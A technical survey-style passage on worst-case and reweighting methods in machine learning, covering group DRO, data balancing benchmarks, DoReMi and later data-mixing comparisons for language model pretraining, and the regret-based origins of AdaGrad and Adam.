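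The argument about zero loss leaves open whether the weights might still lead training to a better one of the many models that fit the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that under certain assumptions they do not. The theorem applies to any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted training loss,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)} L(w, z_i),$$

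where the weights add up to 1 and may change at every step *t*. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all have this form.

The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. The gradient for example *i* is a multiple of its input *xᵢ*, so training can only add linear combinations of the inputs to the starting parameters. Exactly one such combination fits all the labels. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to that solution, and the example weights affect only the path and speed of convergence.

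For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) with label 3 and (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and the parameters start at zero. The parameters are always *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. Fitting both labels requires 2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2, b = −1 and the final parameters are (2, −1, 1). Giving the first example 90% of the weight leads to the same final parameters.

Zhai and colleagues showed that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and the weight on each example converges to a positive value. They extended the result to very wide, fully connected networks. The parameters of such a network move so little in training that it behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at initialization. In the limit of infinite training, its predictions differ from those of an ERM network with the same initialization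 by an amount of order (width)^(−1/4). The proof also requires the last layer's weights to start at zero and the activation functions to be smooth, which excludes those in ResNet-50.

Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss, which approaches zero as the parameters grow but never reaches it. However the training examples are weighted, the parameters of a linear model converge in direction to the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary. The logistic loss of a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially with its margin, so multiplying the example's weight by 100 has about the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. Zhai and colleagues could not extend the result to unregularized networks, because the linear approximation fails when the parameters grow without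 limit. The theorem therefore supports the explanation for Sagawa and colleagues' results but does not strictly cover their experiments.

With a penalty on the parameters, the example weights again affect the fitted model. In the two-example problem, suppose the loss is half the squared error and the penalty is 0.25 times the squared length of the parameter vector. Moving from equal weights to 90% of the weight on the first example reduces its error from 1.13 to 0.69 and raises the error on the second from 0.38 to 0.89.

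For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the regularized model's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order √ε. Regularization therefore has to be strong enough to leave a noticeable training loss before reweighting can change the predictions much.

### Simple balancing when the groups are known

The theorem says that the final model depends on which examples are in the training set, so deleting examples can achieve what reweighting them cannot. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested this by discarding examples at random until all groups were as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds that leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. (Their table of group sizes swaps the two kinds of bird.)

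They compared seven methods on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments where the task is to recognize toxic ones. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. Just Train Twice (JTT) is one of the methods that need no group labels for training. It trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

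| Method | Uses group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting classes | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Discarding to balance classes | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting groups | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
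| Discarding to balance groups | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO had the highest average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averaged 82.2% to group DRO's 81.3% and trained about seven times faster. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where few sentences contain negation words and the model must still learn other features from the rest of the data.

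When they considered only runs with weak regularization and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for reweighting groups, but by only 1.5 for discarding data. We would expect this from the theorem, since the discarded examples no longer influence the max-margin solution. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing by discarding data lowers the worst-group error of a support vector machine, a kind of max-margin classifier, when the data have heavy tails.

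ERM also did much better against group DRO here than in the original study. With the same type of network, group DRO's lead shrank from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. A broader search over ERM settings, including batch sizes, probably explains much of the change.

More recent tests have not settled the ranking. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares group DRO with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data. Group DRO generally corrected the models more but took longer to train. Most of the training sets had just 800 examples, so the result may not hold for large ones. On one artificial dataset, group DRO improved accuracy on the minority groups but lowered it on the majority groups.

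*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy for a new method than for group DRO and other competitors on Waterbirds, CelebA and two more datasets. Its main comparison covers only methods that use group labels in both training and validation. The method's developers ran the comparison. The large difference in ERM's score between the two earlier studies is a reason to wait for an independent test.

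### When nobody has labelled the groups

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods and used group labels on a validation set to choose settings and stopping times for all of them, including those trained without group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, more than the 7-point gap between ERM and group DRO. Group labels therefore seemed more valuable for a small validation set than for the whole training set.

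Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that worst-class accuracy can substitute for group labels in validation. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained more than 10,000 models, trying 16 random settings per algorithm and then running the best one three times. On six representative datasets, stopping training when worst-class accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15 points below when stopping at the highest overall accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy to compare methods where group labels are missing.

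Without group labels, group DRO can only treat the classes as groups. Used this way, it averaged 64.5% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM, 64.3% for sampling all classes equally and 66.2% for DFR. It did better than ERM on seven datasets and worse on five. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% with ERM to 74.7% with group DRO, which accounts for 60% of the average gain. The gain averages 2 points on the other 11 datasets.

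CVaR DRO, which reweights individual examples rather than groups, averaged 57.8%, less than ERM. Hu and colleagues had found the same weakness with linear models. When Yang and colleagues supplied group labels for training, group DRO improved greatly, while ERM and JTT, which don't train on those labels, did not.

The benefit also depends on what is wrong with the data. Yang and colleagues kept ERM's learned features and retrained the last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets with misleading correlations and by 11.9 points on those with rare classes. It did not change on datasets where some attributes were rare but uncorrelated with the label. On those datasets, balancing the data during feature learning raised accuracy by 1.1 points, so ERM's features are not always good enough.

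Worst-group accuracy also omits some kinds of error. On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of a model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. A model that flags more X-rays as abnormal may miss fewer sick patients in its worst group but raise many more false alarms.

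### Groups missing from the training data

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of known groups. This protection may not extend to a hospital or image style missing from the training data, because it need not resemble any mixture of those in the data. On the SubpopBench datasets with attributes that appear only in the test data, balancing the last layer or the features did slightly worse than ERM.

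*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied this harder problem with DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. The study held out one domain at a time for testing and compared ERM with eight other algorithms, including group DRO with the training domains as its groups. It tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the entire process three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

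Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched the best results at the time. On four standard datasets, its average accuracy was 0.8 to 2 points higher than the best previously published. Part of that lead may come from their larger networks and from training on randomly altered copies of the images, which many earlier studies had not used. Comparisons within DomainBed are fairer because all the algorithms had these advantages. They also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since nobody has validation data from an unknown domain.

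The relation between inputs and labels can change too. The same income and employment history might predict default on a loan in one region and repayment in another. Reweighting records from the first region wouldn't teach a model the second pattern if those records don't contain it. Such shifts matter for the tables of personal data that lenders and hospitals widely use, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers had paid them little attention. WhyShift, by Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023), used tabular datasets to argue that the field needs a language for describing distribution shifts.

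Broader pretraining may help more than a different objective. Yang and colleagues found consistent and significant gains in worst-group performance when they started from image models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. Zhai and colleagues' theorem is consistent with these gains, because in their setting the final model depends on its starting point as well as on the training examples.

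## Minimax data mixing and post-training for language models

Language model pretraining avoids a problem that group DRO had with image classifiers, whose training loss could fall so close to zero that the group weights had little effect. Developers typically show a language model most documents only once or a few times, so its training loss stays well above zero and the weight on each group affects what it learns. Developers also know which documents came from Wikipedia, GitHub or a web crawl, so the data are already divided into groups.

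Choosing the proportions is the hard part. The Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, has default proportions that its makers set by judgement. Google tuned the mixtures for its GLaM and PaLM models based on performance on a set of test tasks. This can require training very many models, and the resulting mixture can overfit to those tasks.

### How DoReMi chooses a mixture

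Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the proportions without any test tasks. The team worked at Google DeepMind and Stanford. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, called the proxy, with group DRO. The groups are the data sources, and the adversary gives more weight to sources where the proxy's excess loss over the reference model is high.
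3. Average the adversary's weights over all the training steps, and set the proxy aside.
4. Draw data in those average proportions and train a large model on them in the ordinary way.

If α_i is the weight on source *i* and θ stands for the proxy's parameters, the game in step 2 is

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \,\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\text{ref})\big],$$

where L_i is the average loss per token on source *i*. The reference model stands in for the best attainable model on each source.

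Suppose the reference model has losses of 2.5, 1.5 and 3.5 on three sources, and the proxy has losses of 3.0, 1.6 and 3.5. The excess losses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The adversary multiplies each weight by e raised to the excess loss and rescales, so equal weights become 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. If it used the proxy's raw loss instead, they would become 0.35, 0.09 and 0.57, with most of the weight on the third source, where the proxy already matches the reference model's loss.

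Xie and colleagues' algorithm differs from this formula only in setting a token's excess loss to zero when the proxy predicts the token better than the reference model does, because the weight update requires non-negative losses. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher on half of a source's tokens and 0.2 lower on the other half, the true average excess loss is zero, but the adversary uses 0.1. The adversary therefore gives more weight to sources on which the two models disagree, as well as those on which the proxy has the higher average loss.

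### The 8-billion-parameter result

For the main experiment, Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture for a model with 8 billion. They compared this model with one of the same size trained on the Pile's default mixture. Both trained for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. They tested both models on five tasks, four on question answering and one on predicting a passage's last word. They also repeated the procedure with smaller and larger proxies. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter models' accuracy in per cent.

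| Task | Default mixture | 70M proxy | 150M proxy | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 20.1 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 29.2 | 22.6 |
| NaturalQuestions | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 44.4 | 41.0 | 46.5 | 51.9 | 42.2 |
| TriviaQA | 24.6 | 26.3 | 30.0 | 34.9 | 32.3 |
| WebQuestions | 6.7 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 20.0 | 21.1 | 22.5 | 26.6 | 22.4 |

With the 280M proxy, average accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and the model reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, or 2.6 times sooner. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one, so the overall saving is closer to a factor of 2.2. With the other proxies, the average gain was only 1 to 2.5 points, and two of the mixtures lowered accuracy on SQuADv2.

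The mixtures themselves also depended heavily on the proxy. The table shows the sources whose weights changed most.

| Source | Default | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web crawl) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| StackExchange | 9.3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |

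Turning the 280M proxy's mixture into the 1B proxy's would mean moving 57% of the total weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that there may be several locally optimal mixtures. They also suspect that the group DRO optimizer works less well for larger models, which would explain why the 1B proxy produced a worse mixture than the 280M one. Either way, the optimizer does not reliably find a single robust mixture for the Pile.

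The choice of reference model matters too. On the eight-source GLaM dataset, Xie and colleagues first used a reference model trained on equal weights, and the resulting mixture gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. They then trained a new reference model on that mixture and repeated the procedure. The second mixture resembled the one Google had tuned on test tasks and reached comparable accuracy, even though some of those tasks were also in the evaluation.

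### Why every source can improve

With the 280M proxy, the large model's loss fell on all 22 sources, including the 13 that received less weight than before, although taking data away from a source would normally be expected to make the model worse on it. Xie and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an example with three sources and a three-token vocabulary. The first source always uses the first token, the second uses the three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third uses them equally often. The model estimates each source's probabilities separately and starts from the assumption that all tokens are equally likely.

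With 10 training tokens from each source, the formula gives squared errors of 0.006, 0.040 and 0.055. Moving the third source's tokens to the other two, five to each, reduces the errors to 0.003, 0.028 and 0. The third source needs no data because the model's starting assumption already describes it perfectly, and a few examples would only add noise. But if the third source kept five of its ten tokens, its error would rise from 0.055 to 0.093.

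Real sources also share vocabulary, grammar and facts, so training on web pages can help a model with encyclopedia articles. DoReMi reduced Wikipedia's share of the training data from 9.2% to 7.0%, but accuracy on TriviaQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, rose by 10 points.

### Worst source and average source

DoReMi has a minimax objective, but Xie and colleagues' headline result is an average over five tasks. They also report that the largest loss on any source fell from 1.71 to 1.46, about as much as the average loss, which fell from 1.64 to 1.40.

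In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the baseline's losses on the 22 sources all lie between 1.58 and 1.71, a surprisingly narrow range for text as varied as source code, emails and the proceedings of the European Parliament. In a later comparison on seven sources, an ordinarily trained model's losses ranged from 2.6 on GitHub to 4.8 on books. Because the 22 losses vary so little, the largest one adds little information beyond the average.

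Their smaller experiments separate the effect of the mixture from that of minimax training. The reference, proxy and final models in these runs were all the same size. Each cell of the table gives the average loss over the 22 sources, followed by the largest loss on any one source.

| Parameters | Ordinary training, default mixture | Proxy trained by group DRO | Ordinary training, DoReMi mixture |
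|---|---|---|---|
| 280M | 2.32 / 2.39 | 2.27 / 2.33 | 2.13 / 2.19 |
| 510M | 2.08 / 2.14 | 2.18 / 2.23 | 2.06 / 2.14 |
| 760M | 1.97 / 2.05 | 2.10 / 2.15 | 1.94 / 2.00 |
| 1B | 1.87 / 1.94 | 2.02 / 2.11 | 1.83 / 1.92 |

At the three larger sizes, the model trained to minimize its worst excess loss had a higher worst loss than the ordinarily trained model, but the mixture derived from the robust model was still useful. Słowik and Bottou proved that a DRO solution is a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture, so it is natural to keep the mixture and drop the robust model. Their theorem does not imply that the robust model will be so much worse.

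Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from reweighting the loss instead of resampling the data. The proxy draws equally from all 22 sources and multiplies each example's gradient by its source's weight. If Pile-CC has 61% of the weight, it still supplies only 4.5% of the proxy's examples, but each counts about 13 times as much as it would under equal weights. The final model is trained on resampled data, so 61% of its examples come from Pile-CC.

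The researchers also tried giving the adversary the proxy's raw loss. With 280-million-parameter models, the resulting mixture raised the largest loss from 2.39 to 2.66 and the average from 2.32 to 2.62. Choosing the sources that were easiest for the reference model raised the largest loss to 4.27. In this experiment, concentrating on the hardest source made the worst result worse, so subtracting the reference loss was essential.

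### Stratified sampling as a baseline

DoReMi's advantage over the Pile's default weights does not show that it is better than other simple choices. In *Aioli* (2025), Chen, Hu and colleagues compared it with stratified sampling, which draws equally from every source and needs no extra training runs. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a cleaned public dataset, and measured the average test perplexity across sources. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.)

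| Sources | Stratified sampling | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| GitHub, C4 (web pages) | 36.0 | 41.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| ArXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 48.5 |
| All seven | 26.4 | 27.1 |

DoReMi did better than stratified sampling on three of the six combinations and worse on the other three, and its shortfalls were much larger than its improvements. None of the four other existing methods in the comparison beat stratified sampling on all six either, including a grid search that used ten full training runs.

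Chen and colleagues explain the failures with a model of how the mixture affects each source's loss. If *p_j* is the share of source *j* in one stage of training, then

$$L_i^{\text{next}} = L_i - b\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j ,$$

where A_ij measures how much training on source *j* reduces the loss on source *i*. This equation fitted their training runs well. DoReMi's updates correspond to a matrix *A* with zeros everywhere off the diagonal, as if training on one source never helped or harmed another. Because transfer between sources is a large part of why mixing works at all, this is a strong assumption. Across methods and datasets, performance was moderately correlated with how closely a method's matrix resembled the one the researchers measured.

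The paper's method, also called Aioli, estimates *A* during training by briefly emphasizing each source in turn and recording how every loss changes. It beat stratified sampling on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points. Aioli was the more reliable method in this comparison, and it is not a minimax method because its objective is the average loss over the sources.

The test was not designed to evaluate a minimax objective fairly, because a method that protects the worst source may give up some average performance. The runs were also short. On combinations of two or three sources, training used 82 million tokens, over a thousand times fewer than in the DoReMi experiments. When Chen and colleagues used even shorter runs to learn DoReMi's weights, its deficit on GitHub and C4 shrank from 5.3 points to 1.8, but its deficit on all seven sources grew from 0.7 to 2.3. The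 weights are evidently sensitive to training length. Xie and colleagues had also noticed this in their runs, where the weights changed rapidly in the first 50,000 steps and then settled.

### Counting tokens

In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) tested DoReMi on larger models, with up to 4.1 billion parameters and 110 billion training tokens. Their data came from Dolma, a public collection of 2.1 trillion tokens. They also considered how long training runs repeat small sources, which earlier comparisons had mostly ignored. For example, Dolma contains 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so if Wikipedia made up 5% of a run of 1.6 trillion tokens, the model would see every article about 22 times.

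UniMax was the best of their nine existing methods. It makes the sources' shares as equal as possible without repeating any source more than a set number of times. Suppose three sources have 10, 100 and 1,000 billion tokens, the budget is 300 billion, and no source may be repeated. UniMax uses all of the first two sources and takes the remaining 190 billion tokens from the third. Equal sampling would go through the smallest source ten times, while sampling in proportion to size would take 90% of the data from the largest.

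Held and colleagues ranked 15 methods, including variants of their own, by the loss on correct answers in coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. They ran DoReMi with three starting mixtures. The table shows mean ranks (1 is best) at the largest scale. In the second setting, they shrank the sources so that a short run repeated them as often as a run of 1.6 trillion tokens would repeat the full sources.

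| Mixture | Plentiful data | Limited data |
|---|---|---|
| UniMax | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Equal shares | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| DoReMi starting from equal shares | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Proportional to size | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| DoReMi starting from proportional shares | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| Hand-set mixture of the OLMo model | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| DoReMi starting from the OLMo mixture | 12.2 | 9.1 |

In all six comparisons, DoReMi ranked lower than the mixture it started from. Where its mean rank was 15 out of 15, it came last on every task. Ranks do not measure the size of the differences, and the researchers had to reimplement DoReMi, but the consistency of the result is hard to dismiss. DoReMi does not limit repetition, which may explain part of its weakness when data are limited, but this explains the results with plentiful data less easily.

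Held and colleagues' own method, UtiliMax, adds estimates of each source's usefulness to the UniMax rule. When a language model made these estimates by rating samples of each source, UtiliMax had mean ranks of 3.4 and 2.9. Most of that performance comes from spreading data widely, which requires no adversary.

### Favourable results near chance

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report results mildly favourable to DoReMi in *DataFlex*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on SlimPajama, using a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy, and repeated the smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. The baseline used the dataset's natural proportions. The main score was accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four answer choices per question.

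| Model and training data | Natural proportions | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B parameters, 6B tokens | 25.27% | 25.84% |
| 1.5B parameters, 30B tokens | 25.51% | 25.97% |
| 3B parameters, 6B tokens | 25.17% | 25.62% |

Guessing would score 25% on MMLU on average. The test has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a score near 25% is roughly 0.37 percentage points, and gains of about half a point could easily be luck. All three differences favour DoReMi, which is weak evidence for it, but models that score near 25% have learned almost nothing that MMLU measures.

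In the run on 6 billion tokens, DoReMi lowered the overall loss from 4.22 to 4.13 but raised the loss on some sources. It improved the raw worst-case loss, since the loss on books, the hardest source, fell from 4.78 to 4.66. However, the loss on GitHub rose from 2.64 to 3.42, which more than doubles the perplexity, and the losses on Wikipedia and StackExchange rose by 0.45 and 0.39. The largest excess over the ordinary model, the kind of quantity that DoReMi is designed to keep small, was therefore 0.78. Liang and colleagues note that DoReMi favoured the largest sources, the opposite of what one might expect from a method meant to protect every group.

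With 30 billion tokens, the trade-off nearly disappeared. DoReMi improved six of the seven sources and was only 0.008 worse on the seventh. But Online Data Mixing, which adapts the mixture during training with a version of the Exp3 bandit algorithm, did better on the worst source, books. It reduced the loss there from 5.33 to 4.75, while DoReMi reduced it to 5.21.

### More groups and noisier weights

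Xie and colleagues had hoped that finer groups would increase DoReMi's benefit, because it helped more with the Pile's 22 sources than with GLaM's eight. They also warned that with very fine groups the adversary might put all its weight on a few bad examples.

Qiao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, used 256 groups formed by clustering about 50 million documents by content. The clustering algorithm can also divide these into about 65,000 or 130,000 smaller groups. The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over 16 tasks in four equally weighted families.

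The best of their 20 ranked models scored 42.2%. It used DoReMi weights for the 256 clusters and a filter that kept the 30% of documents with the highest quality scores in each smaller cluster. A model with the same weights but equal coverage of the smaller clusters instead of the filter scored 39.7%. The next three models in the ranking gave their groups equal weight, and the best of them scored 41.6% without the filter. Nobody trained a model with both the filter and equal weights, so the top result does not show that DoReMi helped.

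DoReMi might trail equal weights in such a setting for two plausible reasons. First, Qiao and colleagues trained their proxy on only 2.5 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the final models. Spread equally over 256 clusters, that is about 10 million tokens per cluster, so the adversary's early choices may reflect noise or temporary differences in learning speed. Second, the weights have to transfer from a proxy with 120 million parameters to a model eight times larger. Neither explanation has been tested. Each model in the ranking also comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two would need repeated runs to confirm.

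None of the later comparisons used worst-group performance as its main measure. Chen and colleagues averaged perplexities, Held and colleagues averaged ranks, and the other two teams used average accuracy. Averaging could hide an advantage if minimax training protected one source while doing slightly worse on the rest. However, Liang and colleagues' results by source show no consistent advantage of this kind, and Xie and colleagues presented DoReMi mainly as a way to train models more efficiently.

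### Choosing groups and prompts in post-training

The same ideas apply to post-training, but the groups and losses are defined differently. When developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, they can group the problems by subject or by how often the model currently solves them. An adversary could then choose which group the next problem comes from, or how many attempts the model makes at each problem.

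Raw failure rates are a poor guide for either decision. Many training algorithms for such problems compare several attempts at the same problem and learn from the differences between their rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k .$$

With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 99% when the success rate *p* is 0.5 but only 8% when *p* is 0.01. An adversary that always chose the group with the lowest success rate would spend most of its attempts on problems that teach the model nothing at that moment. Making 64 attempts would raise the 8% to 47%, but with a fixed budget, that leaves fewer attempts for other problems. The hardest group may also include questions with wrong answer keys.

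Preference data raise a similar difficulty. Suppose two groups of people compare pairs of answers, and the first group's judgements are predictable 95% of the time while the second's are predictable only 60%. Even a perfect model would have an average logarithmic loss of 0.20 on the first group and 0.67 on the second. Group DRO would therefore need to use excess loss here too. But the attainable loss is hard to estimate, since a group may look unpredictable only because it contains people with different but consistent tastes.

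Methods can also weight single examples or tokens. Loss-based reweighting can give those with high losses more weight, as DRO does, or less, as trimming does, so a method with this name is not necessarily a worst-case method.

Liang and colleagues tested a loss-based reweighting method and several ways of selecting examples in instruction tuning, where a model learns from example answers to requests, using 100,000 examples. For Mistral-7B, MMLU accuracy was 39.4% with ordinary training on all the examples and 42.9% with reweighting. For Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding figures were 31.9% and 45.3%. These differences are far larger than those for pretraining mixtures and well above chance.

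On Qwen3-14B, reweighting scored 72.2% on MMLU and 59.6% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.5% and 58.8% for random selection of examples. A method that selects examples by their similarity to the target task scored 64.4% on the mathematics problems. For Mistral-7B, the best method was LESS, which uses gradients to estimate how much each example will help, with 45.2% on MMLU. Adapting the training data to the model or the task clearly helped in these tests, but the methods that aim at a specific target did at least as well on those two measures. All of these scores are averages, and the average over MMLU's 57 subjects can rise while the score on the worst subject falls.

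### What developers publish about their mixtures

Published descriptions of large models mostly report simpler ways of choosing data. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), Chen, Miao and colleagues call sampling each data source in proportion to its size a common default in large-scale training. They consider this and equal sampling strong baselines, but conclude that learned mixtures often perform better for the same budget, especially compared with early rules of thumb.

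Developers of multilingual models have a standard way to protect small languages without an adversary, which is to raise each language's natural share of the data to the power 1/T and rescale, where *T* is called the temperature. With T = 3.33, the value used for Google's mT5 and Meta's XLM-R, two languages with natural shares of 90% and 10% receive 66% and 34%. This gives up some data in the larger language to help the smaller one, as group DRO might, but the developer sets the amount in advance instead of basing it on the losses. For mmBERT, a more recent multilingual model, the developers raised the temperature in steps from 1.43 to 3.33 during training.

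Google set the data weights for GLaM according to each source's size and how well models trained on that source performed on test tasks. OLMo 1.7's developers weighted the sources of this open model nearly in proportion to their size, but doubled Wikipedia's share and halved that of the CommonCrawl web data. Held and colleagues report that no method for these adjustments was released, and suppose that they came from intuition and small experiments. For Llama 3, Meta used language models to classify documents by quality according to a written description of good data. This changes which documents the model is trained on, but does not set the shares of the sources by a minimax rule.

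None of these accounts describes a minimax objective, but they cover only a few models, and a developer that says nothing about its mixture may still have used DoReMi or something like it. The DoReMi paper's acknowledgements mention discussions with members of the team behind Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. People working on a major commercial model therefore knew about the method in 2023, but this does not show whether they used it.

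## Worst-case methods inside standard training recipes

Training a large model requires an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, while a minimax data mixture is optional. The usual optimizers descend from AdaGrad, which was derived by bounding regret against an adversary. Optimizers are therefore among the most likely places to find worst-case theory in frontier models.

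### From a regret bound to AdaGrad

The regret bound for online gradient descent is lowest when the step size is D/√(Σ‖g_t‖²), where *g_t* is the gradient in round *t* and *D* is the largest distance between permitted points. But a learner can't compute this step size without knowing all the gradients in advance. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that the learner can use the gradients seen so far instead, which raises the bound only by a factor of √2.

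Duchi, Hazan and Singer, in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, gave every parameter its own step size of this kind. In its practical version, AdaGrad updates parameter *i* by

$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} - \eta\,\frac{g_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s\le t} g_{s,i}^2}}.$$

If every nonzero gradient is 1 or −1, then after 10,000 rounds AdaGrad with learning rate η moves a parameter by η/100 at a time if its gradient was nonzero in every round. It moves a parameter tied to a rare word by η/10 if that gradient was nonzero in one round out of 100. When a few features are common and most are very rare, AdaGrad's regret bound over *T* rounds is of order ln *d* × √*T* for *d* parameters, while the standard bound for gradient descent is of order √*d* × √*T*. For 10,000 parameters, ln *d* is about 9 and √*d* is 100.

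An earlier method, AROW, used a similar matrix of past data without taking its square root. Duchi and colleagues say the square root in AdaGrad came from their regret analysis. Hazan shows that AdaGrad's regret is within a constant factor of the regret achievable with the best fixed scaling of the gradients chosen in hindsight.

### Adam and its faulty proof

AdaGrad's sum of squares never shrinks, so its step sizes keep falling, and in deep networks they often fall too fast. RMSProp, an unpublished method from 2012, replaced the sum with a moving average that gradually forgets old gradients. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined this with a moving average of the gradient itself:

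$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The operations apply to each parameter separately. The hats denote a correction for starting both averages at zero, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba presented a proof that Adam's regret on convex losses grows no faster than √T, but acknowledged that the analysis did not apply to nonconvex problems such as neural networks.

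The theorem was wrong even for convex losses. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a counterexample with a single parameter *x* between −1 and 1. The loss is *Cx* in every third round and −*x* in the other two, with *C* > 2. If *C* = 3, the losses over three rounds add up to *x*, so the best choice is *x* = −1.

The example uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) = 0.1. Adam then settles into a cycle. The gradient of 3 increases *v* in the same round, so Adam moves left by only 1.05α. It then moves right by 0.76α and 0.97α in the next two rounds as *v* shrinks. Each cycle moves Adam 0.68α to the right overall, so it ends up at 1, the worst point available, with a regret of 2/3 per round. AdaGrad's divisor hardly changes within a cycle, so AdaGrad moves left.

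The faulty proof assumed that the learning rate never increases, which is true of AdaGrad but not of Adam. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the largest *v* seen so far. Their proof also had a gap, which Tran and Le found and repaired in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019).

Language models are not trained with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that Adam fails on some sequence whenever β₁ < √β₂. The published settings for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all meet that condition. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) extended the result to all values of β₁ and β₂ in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, using the same three-round cycle with C slightly above 2.

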